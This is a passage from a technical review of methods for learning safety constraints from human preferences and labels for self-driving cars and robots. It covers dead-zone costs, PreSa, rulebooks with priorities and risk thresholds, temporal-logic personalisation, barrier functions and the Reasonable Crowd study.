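where C is the learned cost of the real trajectory. Suppose the learned safety costs are −2 for WAIT, −0.5 for CROSS and 1.5 for SQUEEZE. The viewer then labels WAIT safe with a probability of 0.88, CROSS with 0.62 and SQUEEZE with 0.18.

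Adding 10 to every cost doesn't change comparisons between real trajectories, but it makes the fit much worse once safety labels are included. For a viewer who labels WAIT and CROSS safe and SQUEEZE unsafe, the total loss rises from 0.80 to about 17.5. The labels therefore determine the zero point, which comparisons leave arbitrary.

If safety depended only on clearance, a few labels would locate the limit quite precisely. Suppose a viewer labels a pass at 1.5 m safe and one at 0.6 m unsafe. Four more labels, each for a pass halfway between the closest pass labeled safe and the widest labeled unsafe, would narrow the gap to less than 6 cm. In practice, she may accept 1.2 m from a car crawling past and reject it at 50 mph, so she has to label whole trajectories, and the algorithm needs many more labels.

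Different people may also imagine different limits. If a passenger always labels SQUEEZE safe and a cyclist always labels it unsafe, the best-fitting cost is 0. This puts SQUEEZE exactly on the limit, where neither person would place it.

### Right labels, wrong average

Li and colleagues apply the usual limit on average cost to the learned cost, and set it at zero. They point out that a learned cost can rank every trajectory correctly, and put every one on the correct side of the limit, and still get the average wrong. Take ten trips by the same policy, with costs measured from the limit:

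| | True cost | Learned cost | Learned cost, with 1 added to unsafe trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven safe trips, each | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Trip that drifts over the line | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Trip that clips a kerb | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Trip that ends in a pile-up | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Average of the ten | 1.0 | −0.25 | 0.05 |

The learned costs in the middle column match every ranking and every label. But they average −0.25, so the policy passes even though its true average cost is well above the limit.

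The true costs in the example have a heavy tail because the pile-up accounts for most of the damage. Li and colleagues expect this pattern wherever one failure leads to another. For instance, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in danger over the next few seconds.

Fitted costs tend to be roughly symmetric instead, because once the formula predicts an answer with near certainty, a higher cost hardly improves the fit. Ordinary comparisons barely constrain the size of a crash penalty for the same reason.

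The method that Li and colleagues propose, preference-based constrained reinforcement learning, asks more of the unsafe cases. Their learned cost has to exceed a positive number δ, not merely zero. The stretch between 0 and δ is the "dead zone". The loss for an unsafe trajectory changes from −log σ(C) to −log σ(C − δ), with σ defined as for direct preference optimisation, and training pulls the cost upwards with a strength of

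1 / (1 + exp(C − δ))

For an unsafe trajectory with a learned cost of 0.5, adding a dead zone of 1 increases the magnitude of the loss gradient from 0.38 to 0.62. At a learned cost of 3, it increases from 0.05 to 0.12. The dead zone doesn't change the loss for safe trajectories.

Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, the dead zone gives every unsafe trajectory a higher cost at every step of training. Learned costs therefore exceed any given positive level more often, which they call a heavier tail. This is weaker than recovering the true tail, because the proof would still hold if the dead zone only added 1 to every unsafe cost, as in the last column of the table. There the average rises above zero and the policy rightly fails, but the pile-up still has a cost of 3 when it should have a cost of 13. Adding 0.5 would have left the average at −0.1, and the policy would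 have passed. The size of the dead zone is therefore a safety setting that somebody or something has to choose.

In the experiments, the algorithm set the dead zone partly from the data. It first fitted the cost function to 18,000 queries with the dead zone fixed, typically at 1. During policy training, it used another 2,000 queries to adjust the dead zone until the share of trajectories the cost function classed as unsafe matched the share labelled unsafe. The policy was trained to maximise its reward minus a multiple of the learned cost. Training raised the multiplier while the average cost was above the limit and lowered it otherwise, so engineers didn't have to set the trade-off between progress and danger by hand.

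Another term in the loss favours cost functions with more widely spread values, because a nearly flat cost gives a policy little information about how to improve. On one task, removing this term cut the final reward from 23.4 to 20.7 with little effect on the robot's safety. Making the term ten times stronger destabilised training, and the reward ended at 6.5.

### Closer to the limit, with perfect answers

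The main tests used simulated robots and included three tasks in which a robot had to move around obstacles. In Goal it had to reach a place, in Push it had to move a box, and in Button it had to press the right button while other objects moved about. The cost was the number of collisions in a 1,000-step episode.

| Task | Limit | Policy trained on the true cost | Standard Bradley–Terry cost | Cost with a dead zone |
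|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

The standard cost let the robot exceed the limit by about a fifth or more in every task. In Button, it was still slightly more accurate on trajectories than the cost with the dead zone, at 82 per cent against 80. A designer who chose between the two for that task only by how well they predicted people's answers would have picked the more dangerous one.

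Staying within the limit reduced reward only slightly in Goal and Button but by about a fifth in Push. In Goal, the average number of collisions fell from 27.5 with a dead zone of 0.1 to 18.5 with 1 and 16.5 with 2, and reward fell too. Li and colleagues also tried a stricter limit on the standard cost. This reduced collisions, but with a worse trade-off against reward, and it requires knowing the true limit, which in practice exists only in the labels.

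They then ran two highway tasks, one with a blocked road and one with a lane change. The cost covered leaving the road, speeding and getting too close to other vehicles, and the limit was 0.1. The new method finished with costs of 0.07 and 0.08, while the standard one exceeded the limit on both tasks. A better-shaped tail does not obviously explain this, because on the blocked road the two learned cost distributions were 5.9 and 6.0 from the true one on a standard measure of distance, whereas in Goal the distances were 16.8 and 42.7.

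A program, not a person, answered the 20,000 queries in the robot and highway tests, using the true costs to generate the comparisons and labels. The paper acknowledges that its method assumes error-free feedback, but an appendix tests the method with wrong answers. In Goal, the method kept its advantage when 10 per cent of the preference answers were wrong and lost it at 30 per cent.

The dead zone also doesn't fix the usual weakness of a limit on average cost, which is that safe actions can offset unsafe ones. With learned costs of −2 for WAIT and 1.5 for SQUEEZE, a car could squeeze past 57 per cent of cyclists and still meet the limit. Raising the cost of SQUEEZE to 2.5 would only reduce that to 44 per cent.

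### Labels without a learned cost

Gong and colleagues avoid learning a reward or a cost, since errors in either would carry over to the policy. They also drop safety comparisons, which they consider scarce and expensive to collect. Their method, PreSa ("preference and safety alignment"), needs only a preference about the task for each pair of clips and a safety label for each clip.

For the preferences it uses contrastive preference learning, which raises the probability of the actions in the preferred clip. For the labels it gives each clip a score:

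score = β × sum of log(π / π_ref)

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained policy and a reference policy assign to each action in the clip. The score is high if training has made the clip more likely. PreSa subtracts the average score of all clips from the clip's score and converts the difference into a probability that the clip is safe, in the same way as the Bradley–Terry model. Training must keep the average probability given to the correct labels above a set level, such as 0.95.

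The reference policy from the earlier example waits behind half of all cyclists. Suppose that after some training it waits 70 per cent of the time, crosses 28 per cent and squeezes past 2 per cent. If β is 1, the three clips are equally common and each manoeuvre counts as one action, the correct labels get an average probability of 0.76. To reach 0.95 with CROSS still at 28 per cent, the policy would have to cut SQUEEZE to about one cyclist in 7,000. A level of 0.95 can therefore be very strict, at least in an example this simple, even though it sounds like a tolerance of one error in twenty.

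Viewers asked about the task separately from safety will sometimes prefer an unsafe clip, as anyone judging on progress would prefer SQUEEZE. Those answers proved useful. When Gong and colleagues removed every pair in which the preferred clip or both clips were unsafe, average reward on eight robot tasks fell from 0.41 to 0.05, and average cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77, where the limit is 1.

With simulated answers, PreSa stayed within the limit on all nine tasks in a driving simulator, with an average cost of 0.51. A version of Safe RLHF adapted for control averaged 1.25, though it earned slightly more reward. PreSa was less reliable on a set of 21 robot tasks, where its average cost was 1.23.

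Gong and colleagues also had people label clips of two simulated highway tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. The labellers judged which clip did the task better, whether each was safe, and which was better overall, in separate runs to keep one judgement from influencing another. Human evaluators then judged the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each trajectory. The figures are the share of trajectories the evaluators considered safe.

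| Method | Intersection | U-turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa, with task preferences and safety labels | 87% | 83% | 85% |
| One overall preference per pair | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Adapted Safe RLHF | 70% | 55% | 63% |

PreSa also completed the tasks best, but the test was very small, with 10 trajectories per method across three training runs. Even if that means 10 per run on each task, or 60 in all, the gap between 85 and 77 per cent is about five trajectories and could easily be due to chance. PreSa also had more to learn from, since it received a preference and two labels for each pair, while its rival received only a preference. The gap to Safe RLHF is harder to dismiss. But the evaluators still judged about one in seven of PreSa's trajectories unsafe, a rate too high for real roads.

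### Safety hidden in other preferences

Asking separate questions takes time, and a company may already have a large collection of ordinary preferences. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to infer safety preferences from such a collection without any labels. Some passengers want to arrive quickly and others want a smooth ride, but presumably none of them wants to hit anyone, so what all their answers have in common may be a preference for safety.

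Lin and Brown model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared part that deducts a penalty K for every unsafe action. If K is more than twice the largest total the personal part can reach in a clip, everyone prefers every safe clip to every unsafe one. For clips of 100 steps and a personal reward between −1 and 1 per step, this means K must be above 200. They prove that a single reward fitted to unlimited answers from these people also ranks every safe clip above every unsafe one.

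That reward also reflects goals other than safety, however. If one group supplies a large enough share of the answers, the learned ranking becomes identical to that group's. In a test where the majority supplied ten times as many answers as the others, the learned reward favoured both safe behaviour and the majority's goals. A designer who added this reward to the reward for a new task would pass those goals on to the car.

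So Lin and Brown combine ways of behaving instead of rewards. Their algorithm infers each person's user type from their answers and learns a policy, or "skill", for each type. For a new task, a second policy picks a skill at every moment to maximize the new reward. Since every skill should avoid what the whole crowd avoids, a combination of skills should avoid it as well.

On six simulated robot tasks, the two versions of this method had 2 to 3 per cent of the safety cost of a policy trained on the task reward alone. They earned 92 to 93 per cent as much reward as a policy trained with access to the true safety cost. Training on comparisons that concerned only safety did better on the same measures, with 1 per cent of the safety cost and 104 per cent of the reward, so asking about safety separately is still worthwhile where it is possible.

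Lin and Brown simulated the crowd, whose members all shared one standard of safety. Real viewers may have different standards. Two people in Bıyık and Sadigh's driving study, for example, would accept some collisions. The method also can't tell safe driving from a bad habit that everyone shares. If everyone in the crowd is happy to drive slightly too close to the car in front, the skills will include driving that close.

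### What drivers never do

An algorithm can also find a limit without labels by inferring from skilled drivers' behavior what they refuse to do. It is usually given the reward for the task and searches for actions that would earn more reward but that the drivers avoid. If squeezing past would save 30 seconds and no driver ever does it, some constraint probably forbids it.

In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) review this work and note that most methods have to train a new policy for every guess at the constraints, which takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues object that the approach requires detailed demonstrations from experts, who may be unavailable or imperfect.

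Demonstrations also don't show exactly where the limit lies. Drivers who always leave a cyclist 1.8 m show that 1.8 m is acceptable, but not whether 1.5 m is dangerous or just less than they like to leave. The inference also depends on having the right reward. If the algorithm overestimates how much drivers value saving 30 seconds, it will infer a prohibition when drivers were simply willing to wait.

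### How much worse

Labeling driving as safe or unsafe marks where unsafe begins, but a wheel on the verge and a head-on crash get the same label. Pairwise comparisons can rank the two, but Papadimitriou and Brown note that the Bradley–Terry model does not capture "how much more preferable" one is than the other. They give the example of a vehicle that should avoid both pedestrians and tree branches, though avoiding pedestrians is much more urgent.

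They ask a person to sort demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and to say roughly how the gaps between the groups compare. In their example, the gap between good and bad is about twice the gap between bad and very bad. Ten demonstrations in each of three groups yield 300 pairs without anyone comparing two clips directly. The probability of preferring A to B becomes

P(A over B) = σ(R(A) − R(B) − m)

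where R is the average reward per step and m is a margin for the two groups. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, the usual formula predicts the preference with a probability of 0.88. With a margin of 2 the probability is only 0.5, so training keeps pushing the two apart. The algorithm's designer adjusts the margins until the learned rewards show the gaps that the person described.

Like the dead zone, this method subtracts a constant inside the formula, but here the constant reflects a human judgement of severity. However, someone has to give a judgement such as "about twice as bad", which is close to the kind of number that comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary.

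People may find it easier to give a reason than a ratio. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues tested this in a car-racing game. Their system first learned a simulator from 600 recorded drives. A person then drove in the simulator for about five minutes, occasionally leaving the road on purpose, and reviewed pairs of clips from those drives. For each pair, the person first said whether each clip was safe, then chose the better one only if both were safe.

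The answers set a target for the probability that the fitted reward gives the preferred clip. The target is 1 if one clip is safe and the other is not, and 0.75 if both are safe and the person just likes one better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability reaches 0.75 when the rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.1, and widening the gap further would not improve the fit. The probability never quite reaches 1, so training keeps widening the gap between safe and unsafe clips. The person's reason for preferring a clip therefore gives some information about how much worse the other one is, even though the person never states an amount.

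After 500 questions, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than one trained on the same number of plain preferences. It slowed down for bends that the other cars took too fast, and it paid for this with a lower score in the game. The reasons added little work. A question took 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 7.1 for a plain preference, and the whole session lasted about 66 minutes. (At that speed, the 20,000 queries in the experiments by Li and colleagues would take one person 44 hours.)

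The method is much more sensitive to wrong answers about unsafe clips than to wrong answers about safe ones. Kazantzidis and colleagues changed 60 per cent of the answers at random for pairs in which the car stayed on the road throughout, and it still kept off the grass almost as well as before. When they corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, the car coped with error rates of up to 10 per cent, but its driving became drastically worse above 15 per cent. Viewers are perhaps most likely to disagree about pairs with an unsafe clip, because one person can see a near miss as skill and another can see it as luck.

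If both clips are unsafe, the basic form records a tie, so the car cannot learn that hitting another car is worse than touching the grass. For a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore let people name the most serious fault in either clip. The target for hitting a car is at least as high as the target for hitting a pothole, which is at least as high as the target for driving on the grass. The designers set this ranking in advance, and the labellers only report which fault they saw.

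## Ranking rules by priority, and learning preferences within fixed rules

Before the designers of the racing game fixed their ranking of faults, the self-driving company nuTonomy used a similar ranking to specify how its cars should behave. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rulebook as a finite set of driving rules with an order of priority among them.

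Each rule gives every trajectory a violation score, which is zero if the trajectory complies and higher for worse violations. The score must still help the car choose a trajectory when it cannot comply. If a speed-limit rule scores 1 for any speeding, slowing down does not lower the score once the car has broken the limit. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the excess speed. No score is high enough to rule a trajectory out, because the car has to take one even when all of them are terrible.

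So a rulebook contains plenty of numbers, but no exchange rate between rules. One rule can outrank another, two rules can have equal rank, or the designer can leave them incomparable. The order then determines how trajectories compare:

*Trajectory A is at least as good as B if, for every rule on which A scores worse than B, there is a higher-priority rule on which A scores better than B.*

A is strictly better than B if, in addition, B is not at least as good as A.

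Suppose clearance outranks the centre line, and the centre line outranks delay.

| Rule, highest priority first | WAIT | CROSS | SQUEEZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing clearance | 0 m | 0 m | 0.9 m |
| Time over the centre line | 0 s | 4 s | 0 s |
| Delay | 30 s | 2 s | 0 s |

WAIT is worse than CROSS only on delay, and it is better on the centre line, which outranks delay. WAIT and CROSS are both better than SQUEEZE on clearance. The car therefore waits, whereas the original weighted cost made it cross. Under the ranking, the car would still wait if CROSS saved 28 minutes instead of 28 seconds.

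If the designer leaves clearance and the centre line incomparable but ranks both above delay, WAIT remains the best option. CROSS and SQUEEZE cannot be ranked against each other, because each is worse than the other on a rule that nothing outranks. A cost function would have to rank one above the other or score them as equally bad.

The result also depends on which rule covers the lost time. Censi and colleagues tested a car that had to get past a stationary vehicle, and gave top priority to a rule against being blocked. The car crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room when clearance ranked second, but stayed in its lane and passed too close when lane keeping ranked second. If waiting behind a cyclist counted as being blocked, WAIT would go from best to worst, and CROSS would become the best option.

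In another test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, too close for it to stop. When all collisions counted alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that path left more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. With only these two rules, the planner would choose any crash that is someone else's fault over a minor scrape that is the car's.

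nuTonomy's working rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups. They considered every priority open to discussion except putting human safety first, and wanted national regulations to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability.

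Manufacturers could then fill in the rest of the rulebook. They could rank two rules that were not ranked against each other, merge rules of equal rank, or add a new rule below all the others, and none of these changes would reverse a strict preference that the rulebook already implies. However, designers often merge rules by taking a weighted sum, so trade-offs within a rank can still depend on numeric weights, as in an ordinary cost function.

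### Why a rulebook has no cycles

The passenger, the cyclist and the oncoming driver produced a cycle when they voted on pairs of manoeuvres. Censi and colleagues prove that a rulebook cannot produce such a cycle.

Suppose A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, but A is worse than C on some rule, such as delay. Then on delay, either A is worse than B or B is worse than C. By the definition, some higher rule must make up for this, so the three trajectories differ on at least one rule above delay. Consider one of these rules for which the trajectories are equal on everything above it. On that rule, A cannot be worse than B, and B cannot be worse than C, because no higher rule could make up for it. Since the three scores on that rule are not all equal, A must be better than C on it, which makes up for A's worse score on delay. So A is at least as good as C overall, and C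 cannot be strictly better than A.

The proof works for any order of priorities, sensible or not. The rulebook in the table produces the ranking WAIT, CROSS, SQUEEZE. None of the three people held this ranking, and it is the reverse of the passenger's. The rulebook avoids the cycle because a designer has decided in advance whose concern comes first.

### Counting only the risk above a threshold

With the thresholds that Wongpiromsarn adds to a rulebook, the risk-aware score of a plan on each rule is

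max(risk − threshold, 0)

where the risk is a single number that summarises how badly the plan may violate the rule. If the rulebook tolerates 5 seconds over the centre line, CROSS's 4 seconds score zero. CROSS then ties with WAIT on the top two rules and wins on delay. If the tolerance is 3.9 seconds, WAIT wins again, because a tenth of a second over the line outweighs 28 seconds of delay.

In real traffic, the time spent over the line varies. Suppose it is 4 seconds in 90 per cent of passes, 6 seconds in 8 per cent and 12 seconds in 2 per cent, while CROSS is always much quicker than WAIT. Whether CROSS or WAIT ranks higher then depends on how the designer measures risk.

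| Risk measure | What it measures | CROSS's risk | Winner with 5 s tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The average | 4.32 s | CROSS |
| Value at risk, 90% | The lowest time that at least 90% of passes stay within | 4 s | CROSS |
| Value at risk, 95% | The same for 95% of passes | 6 s | WAIT |
| Conditional value at risk, 90% | The average of the worst 10% | 7.2 s | WAIT |
| Worst case | The longest possible time | 12 s | WAIT |

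Value at risk does not reflect how bad the rarest outcomes are. If the worst passes took 60 seconds instead of 12, the value at risk at the 95 per cent level would still be 6 seconds, but the conditional value at risk in the table would rise from 7.2 to 16.8 seconds. Conditional value at risk is therefore better suited to harms with a heavy tail.

Every plan gets one score per rule, whichever measure the designer picks for that rule. The result is an ordinary rulebook that ranks plans instead of finished trajectories, so the proof that a rulebook's preferences can't form cycles still applies.

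Wongpiromsarn's main example shows how much the choice of measure and threshold matters. A car is travelling at 15 m/s, with a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. Avoiding a collision has the highest priority, followed by lane keeping. Traffic flow and comfort come last, with no ranking between them.

| Plan | Chance of hitting a pedestrian | Speed at impact | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|
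| Keep going | 0.1% | 15 m/s | None |
| Brake gently | 1% | 13.2 m/s | Slows traffic a little |
| Brake hard and stop | 0 | – | Holds up traffic, uncomfortable |
| Move 1 m out of the lane | 0 | – | Lane keeping |

Braking gently makes a collision ten times as likely because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. If the rulebook tolerates a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision, the best plan is to keep going. If it tolerates less, the car should stop or move over, depending on whether a deviation of 1 m is within the lane-keeping threshold. (The example has no oncoming traffic, although it was a crash in Romania that inspired it, in which a Tesla swerved around a fallen pedestrian and hit an oncoming car.)

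Braking gently can also win. The collision score is the square of the impact speed, which is 225 for keeping going and 175 for braking gently. If the designer measures the worst case, sets the threshold at 200 and tolerates no deviation from the lane, braking gently and braking hard both satisfy the top two rules. Braking gently then wins because it holds up traffic less and is more comfortable than braking hard. This ranking has no cycles, but it is absurd because the threshold allows hitting a pedestrian at 48 km/h and the winning plan makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping going does.

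Setting the thresholds therefore still requires numeric judgement. Deciding how long a car may spend over the line is easier than deciding how many seconds of delay a second over the line is worth, and safety labels can help with it where comparisons cannot. But a threshold doesn't account for how much time crossing the line saves. A driver might accept 4 seconds on the wrong side of the road to save 28 seconds but not to save one. With a tolerance of 5 seconds, CROSS ranks higher in both cases.

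### Finding the best plan

Comparing two plans is quick, but a planner has to search a continuous range of them. Penlington and colleagues show that the search can get stuck if it minimises violations of the highest rule first, then the second without making the first worse, and so on, because the search at each level ignores the rules below it. Their alternative starts with a weighted sum of all the rules and gradually shrinks the weights of the lower ones.

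They tested both planners on 15 versions of a scenario in which another car cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam. The level-by-level planner stayed behind the traffic every time. The new planner moved into a free lane in 14 versions, and its trajectory was better by the rulebook in 13, ignoring differences of up to 0.001 on each rule. In the other two versions, it briefly broke the speed limit or ended up on the hard shoulder. In 150 ordinary scenarios, the two planners tied in 117.

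In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (September 2026), Wongpiromsarn searches for the best policy by dividing the range of policies into boxes and evaluating the risk at the centre of each. If the risk cannot change faster than a known rate, this evaluation bounds the risk everywhere in the box, so the algorithm can discard boxes that cannot contain the best policy. The search can stop at any time, and for each rule it returns an upper limit on how much the chosen policy could still improve.

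In a simulated motorway merge, the rules covered collisions, braking by the car behind, headway and comfort, in that order of priority. The algorithm started from a smooth path that ignored the other cars and made the car behind brake too hard. It then found a policy that met the first three thresholds and came closer to meeting the fourth. The search took about 50 milliseconds, excluding the time spent evaluating the risks. The guaranteed limits depend on how fast the risks can change, which Wongpiromsarn estimated from samples.

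The thresholds in this test look surprisingly loose. The desired headway was 3 seconds, but the rule allowed an average shortfall of 2 seconds in the worst tenth of cases, which leaves an average gap of 1 second. For collisions, the threshold was an average overlap of 1.5 cm between the cars in the worst ten (5 per cent) of 200 simulated scenarios. A policy that crashed in one of the 200 would pass if the cars overlapped by no more than 15 cm. These may just be convenient settings for a demonstration, but a reader who saw only the order of the rules would expect much stricter limits.

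A priority order can also help to judge past driving. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) first look for a trajectory that satisfies every rule, and relax the rules according to priority if none exists. They then fail a recorded trajectory if their controller can find another that violates the rules less, given their priorities, so an examiner has a better trajectory to point to as well as a low score.

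### Comparisons among lawful trajectories

Engineers can also specify fixed rules formally and use people's comparisons to decide only what the rules leave open. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a passenger who likes the car to roll through stop signs. An ordinary learning method would learn this habit, but their method cannot.

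They write the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. It has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and every formula has a satisfaction score. For a simple condition such as "clearance is at least 1.5 m", the score is the margin, so a pass at 1.8 m scores 0.3 and SQUEEZE scores −0.9. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. The trajectory satisfies the formula if the final score is positive and violates it if the score is negative.

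Karagulle and colleagues multiply the scores inside the formula by positive weights. Suppose the rule is "always leave at least 1.5 m and stay below the speed limit", and two lawful passes have these margins:

| | Spare clearance | Speed below the limit | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 0.25 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass A | 0.4 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Pass B | 0.9 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 | 0.225 |

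The first weights favour A, and the second favour B. Multiplying scores by positive weights never changes their signs, so it can't change the sign of their minimum or maximum either. SQUEEZE therefore scores below zero whatever the weights, and every lawful pass with some margin scores above zero. If a passenger prefers an unlawful trajectory to a lawful one, no weights can fit her answer, so the algorithm fits as many of her other answers as it can.

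In a pilot study, eight people per scenario compared 50 pairs of lawful simulated trajectories. One scenario had a stop sign and the other had a pedestrian crossing. For each split of a person's answers into 35 training pairs and 15 test pairs, the algorithm tried 1,000 random sets of weights. It correctly predicted 77 per cent of the test answers at the stop sign and 91 per cent at the crossing. A Bradley–Terry model predicted 76 and 88 per cent, so fixing the rules did not noticeably reduce how well the method predicted people's preferences.

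Karagulle and colleagues then tested models of one participant's preferences on 100 pairs in which only one trajectory stopped lawfully at the sign. The Bradley–Terry model, which was trained only on lawful driving, scored the lawful trajectory higher in just 40 per cent of pairs. After 50 of the mixed pairs were added to its training data, it did so in 87 per cent of the rest. The new method scored 100 per cent both times, as the proof guarantees. The more useful result is that an ordinary learned score can fail badly on a kind of driving that its training data left out.

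### Preferences inside a safety filter

Control barrier functions enforce fixed limits while the car is moving. Engineers choose a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, then require

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

for some positive k. The closer the car is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach it.

Suppose for simplicity that a car approaching a cyclist from behind can change speed instantly. Let h be the gap between them beyond some minimum, and let the car close that gap at no more than k times h. If k is 0.5 per second, the car may close the gap at up to 5 m/s when h is 10 m and 1 m/s when h is 2 m, but not at all when h is zero. If k is 2 per second, it may approach four times as fast. Both values keep the car from breaching the minimum gap in theory, but they would feel very different to the cyclist, so people's comparisons could reasonably help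 choose between them.

Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, tuned a filter of this kind on a four-legged robot. After each round of trials, a person compared how well the robot performed and labelled its behaviour safe or unsafe. The algorithm then chose new settings, mostly avoiding those it expected the person to call unsafe. They report safe and effective behaviour in simulation, in the laboratory and outdoors. This was the first use of preferences to tune a barrier-function controller. Because the trials used a walking robot, they give little evidence of how the method would work in traffic.

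The filter's guarantee depends on accurate models and sensors. Engineers can add margins for measurement errors and outside disturbances, but Cosner and colleagues explain that combining several makes a robot extremely cautious. In practice, engineers give up part of the theoretical guarantee and tune the margins until the robot performs acceptably. If comparisons guide that tuning, they also affect the robot's protection, and a person who sees only successful trials may favour margins that are too small.

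A valid barrier function is also hard to construct. Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022) write in *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function* that engineers can usually find a cautious one that permits only part of the safe region. They train a neural network to recover more of that region. Because the learned controller might be unsafe during training, a separate controller has to protect the system until training ends.

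### What the fixed rules guarantee

Censi and colleagues claim that a car can learn its lower rules from data "without ever compromising safety", even if the data are adversarial. This is true in a narrow sense, since no preference about comfort can make the car accept a worse score on a higher rule. But they also propose learning the minimum clearance itself. If the car learned from bad data that 0.6 m was enough, SQUEEZE would no longer violate the clearance rule. It would tie with WAIT on the centre line and win on delay. The car would then pass cyclists too closely, even though the rule against collisions was still at the top.

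Thresholds weaken the claim further. Once a plan's risk is below the threshold, the lower-priority rules decide, so a passenger's preference for speed can raise the risk as far as the threshold allows.

The method of Karagulle and colleagues has a similar gap when no lawful trajectory is available. Suppose the car must either pass 0.9 m too close to a cyclist or exceed the speed limit by 0.5 m/s. With equal weights, passing too close scores −0.9 and speeding scores −0.5, so the car speeds up slightly. With weights of 0.25 on clearance and 1 on speed, the scores are −0.225 and −0.5, so the car passes too close. Someone who had only compared lawful passes would have unknowingly decided which rule the car breaks in an emergency. A rulebook that ranks clearance above the speed limit would prevent the close pass.

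These guarantees apply to the situation as the car perceives it. If its sensors overestimate clearance by 30 cm, a pass at 1.2 m is measured as 1.5 m and counts as lawful. An extra 30 cm of margin would fix that, but would also rule out some safe passes. Missing an object altogether is worse. In the pedestrian study, the formula applies its special restrictions only while a yes-or-no signal indicates that someone is on the crossing. If the detector misses the pedestrian, a car that drives over the crossing within the speed limit satisfies the rule, whatever weights the passengers' comparisons have produced.

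## What people's comparisons of driving reveal

Simulated answers can show whether an algorithm recovers a known cost, but not what people want from a car. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) collected answers from real drivers and used them to compare a rulebook with learned models.

The researchers, most of whom worked at the self-driving company Motional, built 92 traffic scenarios in a simulator and 576 ways of driving through them. Few of the drives were faultless. The weather was always sunny, there were no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and other road users did not react to the car. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 65 people watched pairs of videos of the same scenario and picked the "more reasonable" driving. To qualify, they had to report having driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and pass a test of easy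 pairs. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

Helou and colleagues also wrote 14 driving rules and scored how badly each drive violated each rule. Every model used only these scores. One was a logistic regression, which here is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of violations as the cost. Another was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and is much harder to inspect. Experts wrote the rulebook without seeing any of the answers. It left 118 pairs unranked, so a small decision tree trained on the answers ranked those.

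The researchers used everyone's answers to fit a Bradley–Terry score to each drive, then counted the higher-scoring drive in each pair as the correct answer.

| Model | Correct on all pairs | On 180 near-ties | On 763 near-unanimous pairs | Annotators who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% | 61% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% | 71% |
| Rulebook plus decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% | 76% |

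On the pairs it could rank, the rulebook alone agreed with the annotators' aggregate answer 78.9 per cent of the time. The median annotator agreed with the aggregate on 84.1 per cent of pairs. A model could score higher than that, up to 100 per cent if it always sided with the aggregate. Annotators had a slight advantage because their own answers had helped to form the aggregate, while the models were tested on scenarios they had not seen in training.

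The overall scores are uncertain by two or three percentage points, so the weighted sum and the rulebook predicted people's choices about equally well. The weighted sum was fitted to tens of thousands of answers, while experts set the rulebook's priority order without surveying anyone. But both used the same 14 rules, and choosing what to measure was probably a large part of the work.

### A pedestrian and the wrong side of the road

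In one example pair, the car hits a pedestrian in one video and another vehicle in the other. Of 34 annotators, 29 thought hitting the vehicle was more reasonable. The rulebook gives the same ranking, because its top rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. But the logistic regression and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as more reasonable.

A weighted sum can easily make this mistake. Suppose the penalty per unit of severity is 3 for hitting a pedestrian and 1 for hitting a vehicle. A light blow to a pedestrian, with a severity of 1, then gets a penalty of 3, and a vehicle collision with a severity of 4 gets a penalty of 4, so the pedestrian collision is rated less bad. Training does little to prevent this, because a wrong answer about a pedestrian counts no more than a wrong answer about lane keeping. The mistake also barely changes the accuracy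 figures, since one pair is 0.06 per cent of the data. Helou and colleagues considered giving collisions more weight in training but pointed out that about 14 per cent of the pairs already contained one.

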